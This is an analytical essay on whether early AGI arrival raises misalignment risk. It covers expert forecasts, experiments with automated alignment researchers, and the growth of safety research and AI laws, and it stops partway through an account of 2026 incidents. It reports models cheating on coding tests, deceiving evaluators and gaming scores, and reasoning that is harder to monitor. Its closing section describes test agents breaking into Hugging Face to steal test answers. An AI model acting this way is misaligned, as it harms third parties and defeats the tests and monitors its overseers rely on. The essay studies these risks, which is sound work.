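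In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, domain experts' median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI was 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. This increase doesn't contradict the claim that short timelines raise the risk, because the estimates are cumulative. The risk by 2100 includes the risk by 2050, so it could not be lower, whether the experts thought early or late arrival was more dangerous.

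Another group of eleven forecasters put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe at 38% if AGI came by 2070, with individual answers from 4% to 98%. Because this single figure covers the whole period, it doesn't show how the risk changes with the arrival date. It also depended heavily on who answered, since the five forecasters who had not been closely involved in effective altruism before joining the group gave only 23%.

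The institute came closest to asking about arrival dates in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The study asked forecasters for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, meaning a population below 5,000, and then for the same chance assuming a given event had happened. One of the events was AI reaching parity with human intelligence before 2040.

Four experts who were already concerned about AI multiplied their risk estimates by 1.4 on average. Eight superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-range questions, barely changed theirs, with an average multiple of 1.0. The superforecasters' initial estimates averaged about 0.25%, while the wider group of concerned experts started at about 17%.

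The 1.4 compares early arrival with an average over every possible future, not with late arrival. That average includes futures where AI never reaches parity this century and so is much less likely to cause extinction. The ratio could therefore be 1.4 even if the date of parity made no difference to the danger. Suppose an expert thinks the risk after parity is the same whenever it happens, and that there is no risk without it. If this expert gives a 71% chance of parity in time to cause extinction by 2100, learning that it will happen before 2040 multiplies their estimate of the risk by 1/0.71, or 1.4. The concerned experts gave parity before 2040 a 60% chance, so this effect could explain the whole 1.4 only if they thought parity was unlikely to come later in the century, but it could easily explain some of it.

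The same effect should also have pushed the superforecasters' multiple above 1.0, because they gave parity before 2040 only a 53% chance. It stayed at 1.0, which suggests that at least some of them didn't think early parity was especially dangerous. But seven superforecasters multiplied their estimates by 2.5 on average when asked to assume another sign of rapid progress, that revenue from deep learning would double every two years until 2030. One extreme answer can dominate an average in a group this small, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the ratings.

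The concerned experts reacted more strongly to the conditions in which people build advanced AI than to the date. On average, they multiplied their estimates by 4.2 if, by 2070, spending on computing was high, politicians were paying too little attention to safety, and experts agreed that alignment was very difficult. Five experts answered that question, and not all of them answered the one about parity, so the comparison is rough. It fits the idea that a date matters mainly as a clue to how prepared people will be.

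### Whether people with shorter timelines are more worried

Without direct questions about risk by arrival date, the next best evidence is whether people who expect AGI sooner also think it is more dangerous. In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields asked attendees about both, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median attendee gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 and a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

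Attendees with shorter timelines tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), with timelines accounting for about 6% of the variation. With 59 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the survey doesn't quite rule out chance. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 also leaned towards spending more on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less.

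Part of the correlation could come from the question's 2100 deadline. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 is allowing seventy years for things to go wrong, compared with fifty-five for someone who expects it in 2045. The question also covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, including nuclear war.

The choice of attendees could have hidden a stronger correlation. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 has little reason to work on AI safety unless they think AGI is very dangerous, so people with long timelines and low estimates of risk were probably missing from the summit. Nobody in the sample put the 50% date later than 2045. One critic complained that the organisers had invited many people from the same intellectual circle. Friends who discuss AI may come to share both short timelines and high estimates of risk without thinking that one leads to the other.

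Even in a perfect sample, a strong correlation between shorter timelines and higher risk estimates would not show that anyone believed earlier arrival raises the risk. Suppose one respondent expects AGI in 2030 and puts the risk at 60% whenever it arrives, and another expects it in 2045 and puts the risk at 20% whenever it arrives. The respondent with the shorter timeline gives the higher estimate, but both think the arrival date makes no difference to the risk.

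A survey can also show no correlation between timelines and risk estimates even when respondents think later arrival is safer. Suppose a third respondent expects AGI in 2030 and puts the risk at 40% for that date and 20% for 2045. A fourth expects AGI in 2045 and puts the risk at 80% for 2030 and 40% for 2045. Both report a 40% risk for the date they expect, although both think a delay from 2030 to 2045 would halve the risk.

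In the 2022 thread, estimates for 2025–2030 ran from 3% to 99%. People differed so much in their general optimism about AI that comparing one person's estimate with another's could easily hide the effect of arrival dates. Each person in the thread gave estimates for several dates, which removes this problem because a pessimist's estimate for 2030 can be compared with the same pessimist's estimate for 2060. This makes the thread better evidence about the claim than the 2026 survey, even though it is older and its sample is no more representative.

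### How far to trust the estimates

Forecasters have no track record on questions like how AI risk depends on arrival date. According to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the research on long-range forecasting and found no good data on how well people do it. Nobody knows whether skill at predicting next year's events carries over to events decades away. It is even harder to predict the difference between two futures when at most one of them will happen.

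Small differences in wording can also change the answers a lot. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey, gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap can hardly reflect a real expectation. The gap was still 56 years in the next survey. Researchers asked about catastrophe "if AGI arrives in 2030" might give very different answers depending on which of these milestones they had in mind.

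The number of people who agree is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most participants in the 2022 thread had probably read the same essays about serial research and the same replies about overhangs. If those arguments are wrong, 36 people could all be wrong for the same reason. Their agreement would count for more if they had reached it from different evidence, for example if some had managed large engineering projects and others had negotiated arms treaties.

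Still, the estimates are useful because forecasters have to weigh the effects of time against each other, whereas each argument isolates one effect and the models assume that nothing gets worse. Lifland considered that long timelines might mean less time with strong systems and more hostile competitors, and he still thought late arrival was somewhat safer. Other participants may have been less careful, but nearly all of them also thought late arrival was safer, including people who put the overall risk below 15%, which makes the claim harder to dismiss as general pessimism about AI.

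AI Impacts could test whether AI researchers also link risk to AGI's arrival date. It already gives different respondents different versions of its risk question. If it randomly assigned its 1,580 respondents to four arrival periods and gave everyone the same definition of AGI, each group would have nearly 400 people. The answers would still be opinions, but differences between the groups couldn't be attributed to worried forum readers choosing to take part, or to a poll that invited each respondent to give different estimates for different dates.

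## Experiments on whether AI can supply the missing research time

In one of the formal models, a large amount of alignment research by AI systems in the final months almost eliminated the difference in risk between early and late arrival. If AI systems can do that much, their work in those months matters more than the years people spent on the problem beforehand, and early arrival adds much less risk than it seems to.

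OpenAI adopted automated alignment research as its plan in 2023. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, the company's new Superalignment team wanted to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem.

Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, later moved to Anthropic. In January 2026 he argued in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He had been nervous in early 2025 because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests and deceiving their evaluators. Over the next several months, newer models did much better in automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the transcript. Fairly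 simple changes to the training data had large effects.

Leike thinks people don't need to align superintelligence directly if they have an AI system that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it well. They can check its work because it is in their own field. He argues that if people could eventually find out how to align superintelligence, an AI researcher of the same ability could too.

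By the end of 2025, Anthropic's Claude models were writing almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll around that time, the company's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. That makes the tools about as useful as 11 to 33% more staff, which helps but is far from enough to replace decades of research.

### Handing over unfinished research

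Vladimir Nesov argued in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that theoretical work that would take people decades is worth doing even if superintelligence is only a few years away, because AIs could take over whatever is unfinished. Even partial progress would help people direct the AIs towards a promising line of research, instead of relying on the AIs' own judgement about what to study. He had in mind subjects such as decision theory and agent foundations, the theoretical study of systems that pursue goals.

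In reply to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nikola Jurkovic wrote that AI researchers will pursue a programme only if company leaders, or the AI systems they defer to, choose it, so theorists should make their work credible to those leaders. Others disagreed about whether outsiders could do the work with publicly available models, since companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research. One commenter thought short timelines still make long-range theory about ten times less useful, and warned that a flawed programme could entrench bad ideas in the AI's work.

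Under Nesov's argument, the early arrival of AI is less of a disadvantage, but it is still one. If human research determines how well people can direct AI researchers, a later arrival gives people more research to hand over and more time to discard programmes that lead nowhere.

### Agents with a score to improve

AI agents have done well at alignment tasks where a test can measure progress. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that retrains language models to remove safety faults such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It reduced these faults more than methods that didn't adapt to their own results.

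*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers on a problem closer to superintelligence. The task was to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. According to a secondary account by Intelligibberish (2026), nine agents recovered 97% of the performance lost through weak supervision in five days, at a cost of $18,000, while two researchers recovered 23% in seven days. Claw Times, also a secondary source, adds that the researchers spent their week tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents therefore beat a short attempt to improve old methods, which is much easier than beating years of work on new ones.

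In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could fix ten faults in other models, including deception, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to train it out of a small open model. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again. They weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, and they never saw the test questions.

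Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result it closed. They took the geometric mean over three to five tests, so a method had to improve the model on every test to score above zero. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test that the agents had not been working towards. The methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large.

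For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven faults after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test their ideas and revise them. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check for damage and scored above zero. A researcher who could have run the experiment once and fixed an obvious problem might have done much better. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it probably includes some luck. An earlier version, on Anthropic's blog, was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and restricts the claim to "well-characterized"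 failures.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's alignment score in automated audits to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. This is the most relevant result for Leike's plan, because a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. But Anthropic had already given the early version some alignment training, and the audits measured only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to fix. Anthropic also acknowledges that the researchers didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how companies make models more capable.

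### Agents without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question, which is close to alignment research, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data encounters data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and further credit for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

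The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents managed all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed eleven collaborators in advance, and nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

Their judgement was the problem. Both agents started with reasonable ideas similar to those of the original authors, but abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

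Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. But a second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways. The experiment shows that the agents couldn't do months of research in a week, as they would have to do to make up for lost time. It doesn't show that people would have done better in six days, because the original authors had spent months on their papers.

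### Whether the automated tasks are the hard ones

Chen's and Kirgis's agents ran on the same model, so the type of task probably explains much of the difference in their results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), divides research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. Some research tries to raise a number, such as a test score. In what he calls normal science, people have to judge whether an experiment was worthwhile and what it means, but further experiments can correct them. In conceptual research, people have no experiment or proof when they need the answer, so they can only think and argue about it.

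The agents improved numerical scores but failed at two ordinary scientific tasks. None of these experiments tested conceptual research, though Carlsmith expects aligning superintelligence to require a good deal of it. Such research includes working out how a system might deceive its developers before any system does so, and judging whether the evidence shows that the next model is safe to build.

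Leike accepts that today's alignment work is on "easy mode", because people can still understand what models produce. With a superhuman system, researchers would be trying to improve scores on a test that people can't inspect and don't fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks with no clear standard of success and made little progress. Current models provide some evidence about the harder problem, since they haven't become the ruthless optimisers that some theorists expected, but that evidence comes from systems that people can still correct.

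Leike replies that researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas, and that judgement takes up only a small part of their time. Suppose a project takes ten months, nine for engineering and one for judgement, and AI makes the engineering twenty times faster. The project then takes about a month and a half. If judgement takes five of the ten months, the project still takes more than five months. Kirgis's results suggest that even the first calculation is too optimistic for current agents, because bad judgement can make the whole project worthless.

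Carlsmith thinks people may be able to build an AI alignment researcher as good as the best human experts without any major conceptual advance. They could first automate experimental work, then use the automated work to find better ways of judging conceptual work. This is plausible, but it requires agents that are good at normal science, which Kirgis's agents were not.

The successful experiments also depended on many years of human research. People had identified the faults, built the tests and published the methods that the agents extended. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' proposals used the same basic approach, which built on a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the agents' result for sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7% of the gap, though they tried this only once. Giving agents a researcher's idea as a starting point made no difference across 30 runs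 with one and 30 without. But both groups had the same survey, so this doesn't show that the agents could have managed without earlier human work.

### Whether people can check the results

AI systems doing research could produce thousands of papers in the final months before superintelligence, and people would have to decide which to believe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could go catastrophically wrong even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. In their scenario, each generation of AI helps to assess whether the next is secretly pursuing a goal of its own, which requires combining many indirect tests.

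Shared mistakes can make the tests' combined evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose ten tests of a dangerous model each have a 30% chance of wrongly finding it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and they all wrongly find the model safe when it is false, that chance is at least 10%.

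Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be harder to check than human research, although human researchers share assumptions too. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI agents also make errors that reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Leike suggests having AI systems replicate the most interesting findings many times to gain confidence in them. A reader of his essay objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may all make the same ones. In Chen's main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed suspected cases of cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method hoping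 for a luckier score. None of those attempts became a reported result. The low rate is encouraging, but Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, but mixed them in with minor complaints. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. Since there were only two papers and both were bad, we can't tell whether it was a good judge or would have rejected anything.

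Carlsmith is more hopeful that people can learn to check work they couldn't have done themselves. Researchers could withhold recent results in a specialised field from an AI system's training, then see whether non-specialists working with the system can reach the right answers. Automated researchers could run many such experiments and improve the methods quickly. But he warns that an AI system with hidden goals might sabotage the research or hold back its best work. He also thinks people could run out of time even with a trustworthy AI researcher as good as the best human experts.

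### Whether capabilities research speeds up as much

AI labour helps little if it speeds up capabilities research as much as alignment research. Suppose that, at the pace of human research, superintelligence is ten years away and a solution to alignment is twelve. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster, superintelligence arrives after a year and the solution about ten weeks later. For the solution to arrive first, AI would have to make alignment research more than twelve times faster.

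There are good reasons to expect AI to help capabilities research more than alignment research. Developers can usually measure whether a model has become more capable, and if an experiment fails, they can try again. If they wrongly judge a powerful system to be safe, they might not get a second attempt. Chen's agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect harder alignment failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time. Studying those failures would allow far fewer attempts, so alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities.

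Carlsmith points out some advantages for alignment research. Its experiments often need less computing power. AI systems that cheat or flatter their users also get in the way of capabilities research, so companies have commercial reasons to fix these problems. The poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found would slow capabilities research too, at least where it depends on open-ended questions, though they don't know how much of it does. If companies can make models more capable mainly by raising scores, while alignment increasingly depends on judgement, agents like the current ones will speed up capabilities more than alignment.

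None of these experiments compared the two speed-ups directly. The balance also depends on how companies use their AI researchers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Greenblatt's view that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". A company could assign most of its AI labour to safety for several months, and Bostrom assumes a pause of this kind when he describes a burst of safety progress once AGI exists. If AGI arrives early and in a close race, companies may be less willing to pause. They would then get less safety research from AI when they also had fewer years of human research to build on.

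### What would show that AI labour replaces years

In a direct test, researchers would give AI agents a few weeks to solve an alignment problem that took people several years. The agents' training data and anything they could read would predate the human work. Bowkis and colleagues propose using completed research that an agent hasn't seen in training, because people already know the answer. Experts would compare the agents' solution with the human one without knowing which was which, and try the agents' method on a newer, stronger model. Researchers should also plant errors in some of the agents' papers to see whether the experts catch them.

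A second group of agents would work on another unsolved part of the problem with access to five more years of human research, while the first group worked on the same part without it. If both groups did equally well, those five years would have added little that AI couldn't supply in weeks, and AI's early arrival would be less of a disadvantage. If the second group did much better, AI labour would be increasing the value of human research instead of replacing it, and a later arrival would still give AI more to work with.

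The same agents would also need to work on a capabilities problem that had taken people about as long. Suppose they did five years of alignment research in five weeks but five years of capabilities research in one week. This would show that AI can do alignment research very quickly, but superintelligence would still arrive before the alignment research was finished.

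## Whether safety research and regulation have kept pace with AI

AI agents can't yet do years of open-ended alignment research in a week, so the amount people do still matters. The claim that advanced AI is more dangerous if it arrives early also assumes that people would use extra years well. Since 2020, organizations have hired more safety researchers and spent more money on safety, and governments have passed the first laws on advanced models, but AI has also improved very quickly.

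### How fast AI has improved

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, measures a model's "time horizon" by comparing its success on tasks, mostly in software, with how long skilled people need for them. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is about a sevenfold increase each year. Later measurements also show it doubling about every four months.

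METR's previous set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days. On the new set, its horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models were the same, so the trend became steeper only because METR measured them differently. The tasks also suit AI better than much real work, because they usually have a clear measure of success. A long horizon doesn't mean that a model has the judgement Kirgis and colleagues found missing in open-ended research.

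*METR Time Horizons Now 10x/Year* (2026) estimates that METR time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable part of companies' spending on computing power.

### Researchers, papers and money

Known AI safety organisations had an estimated 300 full-time technical researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025. Including policy, advocacy and other non-technical staff, the totals were about 400 and 1,100. A curve fitted to the number of technical researchers since 2010 grows by 21% a year, doubling in a little over three and a half years. At METR's rate, the time horizon doubles ten times in that period.

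The estimate omits many academics, Chinese research groups and company employees who work on safety part of the time. It also includes some governance staff who mostly study other subjects. Later counts have tended to include people whom earlier ones omitted. The figure for technical researchers in 2016, for example, has risen from under 50 to more than 100, so the figures for recent years may also be too low.

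If total research effort keeps growing by 21% a year, each year of delay in reaching superintelligence lowers the risk by about 1.4 percentage points in the earlier model of a problem of unknown difficulty.

Safety research has grown much faster at academic conferences. *Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Papers on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable AI rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of each year's papers. Most of the increase came after 2023, when the share was still 1.5%. A separate count of three of these conferences found almost the same shares, and 8.3% at the two held so far in 2026. Both counts used DeepSeek models, so they could contain the same mistakes, although Silva also checked samples with another developer's model.

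The ten conferences published about 1,250 more safety papers in 2025 than in 2020, and about 12,000 more papers on other topics.

Few of the safety papers directly address the failures that people with short timelines fear most. Silva, whose main argument is that safety research ignores harm to Black communities, found that only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about controlling possibly misaligned models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. About 72% were about what happens inside models, how to attack them to find weaknesses, or how to train them to behave well. Conference counts leave out the company reports and online posts in which researchers publish much of their work on scheming and control, so the figure of 28 understates the field's total work on these problems. Research on what happens inside models could also prove very useful for detecting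 misalignment.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to judge from titles whether research from three companies was about safety. It found that the share of safety research was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. The samples are small, with 59 posts from OpenAI and 86 from Anthropic, and Anthropic's share may have fallen only because the company started to write more about its products.

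Funding for AI safety has grown fastest in the past year. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $570 million between them in 2025 and are expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice, because funders give to each other. The 2026 total also includes an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November.

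Companies spend far more on AI itself. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that this year's investment in AI is on course to exceed the GDP of one of the world's thirty largest economies. The $1.85 billion is well under 1% of that investment, though it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

| Measure | Start | End | Average growth per year |
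|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 2023 | 2026 | About 7-fold |
| Technical safety researchers | 300 (2022) | 600 (2025) | 26% |
| All safety staff | 400 (2022) | 1,100 (2025) | 40% |
| Safety papers at ten conferences | 34 (2020) | 1,282 (2025) | About 2-fold |
| Listed safety funding | $570 million (2025) | $1.85 billion (2026, expected) | About 3-fold |

Funding for AI safety can triple in a year, which is faster than the field can train experienced researchers. Training fellowships in AI safety will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice as many people as the whole field employed in 2025. Most are beginners who need supervision, and organisations have too few senior researchers to provide it, so they tend to hire the small number who can already work alone. Coefficient Giving says that organisations "need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans", so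 money received now is worth more than money received in two years. This year's graduates will have about two years of experience if superintelligence arrives in 2028, but if it arrives in 2040, some of them will have trained two or three further generations of researchers.

Whether the table means that safety research has fallen behind depends on how much new safety work each improvement in AI creates. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months. If each doubling requires another 200 researcher-years of safety work, 600 researchers can keep up indefinitely, because they supply 200 researcher-years every four months. If each doubling requires twice as much work as the one before, the field has to grow eightfold every year, and even its funding is growing more slowly than that. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth.

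### How long the laws took

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Legislators added such rules during negotiations, and they took effect in August 2025, just over four years after the proposal. They require companies to document their models, and the makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

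The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply weren't ready. Some duties have moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay shows that one unfinished step can hold up a law that has already passed. It matters less for misalignment than a delay to the rules on general-purpose models would have, because the postponed duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit decisions.

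American states have moved faster. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law takes effect in January 2027, about 18 months later. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires audits starting in 2028, at least about 18 months later.

If the time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in those 18 months. If a model could handle one-hour tasks when the governor signed the bill, its successors could handle tasks of almost three working days when the first audit began. The increase would be about 18-fold at METR's doubling time of 131 days, and about fivefold at the pre-2024 rate of threefold growth a year.

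A law can still be useful even if models improve 23-fold before it takes effect. A duty to publish a safety plan applies just as well to a stronger model, but audits are more likely to become outdated. An auditor might have a good test for whether a model cheats on an hour-long programming task, but none for whether it pursues a hidden goal over several days. Somebody has to develop that test, try it out and teach auditors to use it, and another 18 months of progress at the same rate would again make models 23 times as capable by this measure.

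### Whether newer models are better aligned

More researchers and laws reduce the risk of misalignment only if they lead to better-aligned models or stop developers from using bad ones. Most evidence about whether models are becoming better aligned comes from the companies that make them. For example, Leike reported that Anthropic's models improved in automated audits in 2025. This is encouraging because the models also became more capable during those months, so alignment and capability can improve together, at least for a while.

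One important safeguard, however, seems to have weakened. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, or have another AI read it, to look for signs of deception. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. If Astra had worse goals than those models, people would be less likely to notice, though the finding doesn't mean that it does.

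Comparing one generation of models with the next is difficult because companies change their tests as models improve. A new audit may be harder than the old one, or may cover faults that nobody had thought of. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR changed its tasks. Changing an audit could shift an alignment score as much. Newer models are also better at recognising tests, so they could behave better in an audit without behaving better elsewhere.

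Some published figures, such as Anthropic's overall risk ratings for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, measure risk instead of alignment. These ratings depend on how the model tends to behave, how much harm it could do, and how well the company can contain it. A better-aligned model can therefore be riskier. Suppose an older model sabotages one task in a thousand and its successor sabotages one in two thousand. If people give the successor ten times as many unsupervised tasks, it will commit five times as many acts of sabotage, and each could do more damage because the model is more capable.

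Outsiders check some of these company reports. According to its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models and assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several models.

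Independent checking is rare in alignment research. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), none of the alignment papers examined included independent verification, although many stated their limitations. An increase in safety papers therefore doesn't guarantee a similar increase in results that developers can rely on.

### What the extra years contributed

If the best models of 2026 are better aligned than those of 2025, that supports the claim that time helps, since researchers had another year to work on them. But other changes in the same year could also explain the improvement. Researchers had more colleagues, more money and better AI tools, and they had just watched models cheat on tests and deceive evaluators. The models had also become better at understanding instructions.

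More data of this kind wouldn't show how much a year by itself contributes to progress on safety. Researchers would need to compare periods in which AI progressed at different speeds but safety funding and public alarm stayed the same. Since 2020, AI capability, safety effort and public alarm have all risen together, so researchers have no such periods to compare.

In the 2010s, advanced AI seemed far away to most people, and few worked on making it safe. The number of safety researchers grew slowly, and the field was still tiny at the end of the decade, though it grew much faster afterwards. This is rough evidence that extra time alone does not reduce the risk, although some work from the decade, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, later proved valuable.

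### Progress as a source of safety effort

Fast progress may have attracted the researchers and money and prompted the laws. The timing is consistent with this. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, non-technical safety work began to grow faster in about 2023, and the share of safety papers at conferences more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. EU legislators developed their rules for general-purpose models as those models were becoming widely known.

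The newcomers also came largely from outside the existing safety community. In the count of three conferences, an established safety organisation or funder was behind five of the nine safety papers in 2019, but only 150 of the 954 examined in 2026. Many of the other authors are probably AI researchers who began studying the safety of language models after these became central to their field.

The evidence on funding is mixed. In July, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had supported AI safety for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly concerned donors. By November, Manifund also listed a German technology investor's commitment of €50 million over three to seven years, and Nvidia's promise of $250 million worth of computing power over five years for research in Britain on the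 safety and security of AI agents.

Established funders can respond to progress as well. Coefficient Giving says it is giving more, and faster, partly because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner. The head of its AI work also expects it sooner than before, citing rapid progress and AI companies' growing revenue. Progress also creates some of the money directly, since the OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from its stake in OpenAI. With slower progress, much of this funding would probably have come later.

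Slower progress could have produced more safety research by the time superintelligence arrived, even if progress is what attracts researchers. Suppose the number of safety researchers depends entirely on how capable AI is, with 400 at one stage, 1,100 at the next and 3,000 at the last stage before superintelligence. If each stage lasts a year, they do 4,500 researcher-years of work. If each lasts three years, they do 13,500.

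How much extra years help depends heavily on when they come. If the three stages still last a year each but begin ten years later, and only 50 people work on safety during those ten years, the delay adds just 500 researcher-years. A world where ChatGPT came later would then have been only slightly better prepared than ours. From 2026 onwards, with more than a thousand people already working on safety, each added year helps much more.

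Alarm might depend on how fast AI improves as well as on how capable it is. People get used to gradual change, and funders who expect superintelligence in 2045 have less reason to approve a grant in 12 days, as Coefficient Giving did for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. In the example, the slower path would produce less research in total only if it attracted fewer than a third as many researchers as the faster path at every stage. That could happen, but only if people reacted very strongly to the speed of progress.

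The same reasoning applies to laws. Suppose legislators act only after they see an alarming model, and their law takes 18 months to come into force. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold before the law takes effect. If it doubles every eight months, it grows about fivefold. With slower progress, the alarming model and the resulting law might come years later, but auditors would inspect models much closer to the one that alarmed the legislators.

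## What the incidents and pauses of 2026 show about warning and response

In 2026, AI companies had to respond to alarming behaviour by their own models. These cases help show whether warnings can still come before superintelligence when progress is fast, and whether people use the time a warning gives them. Most of the cases come from one company, OpenAI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software, so it had switched off some of their safeguards and run the models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face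 incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were looking for the test's answers instead of solving it, and they attacked Hugging Face because it seemed a likely place to find them.

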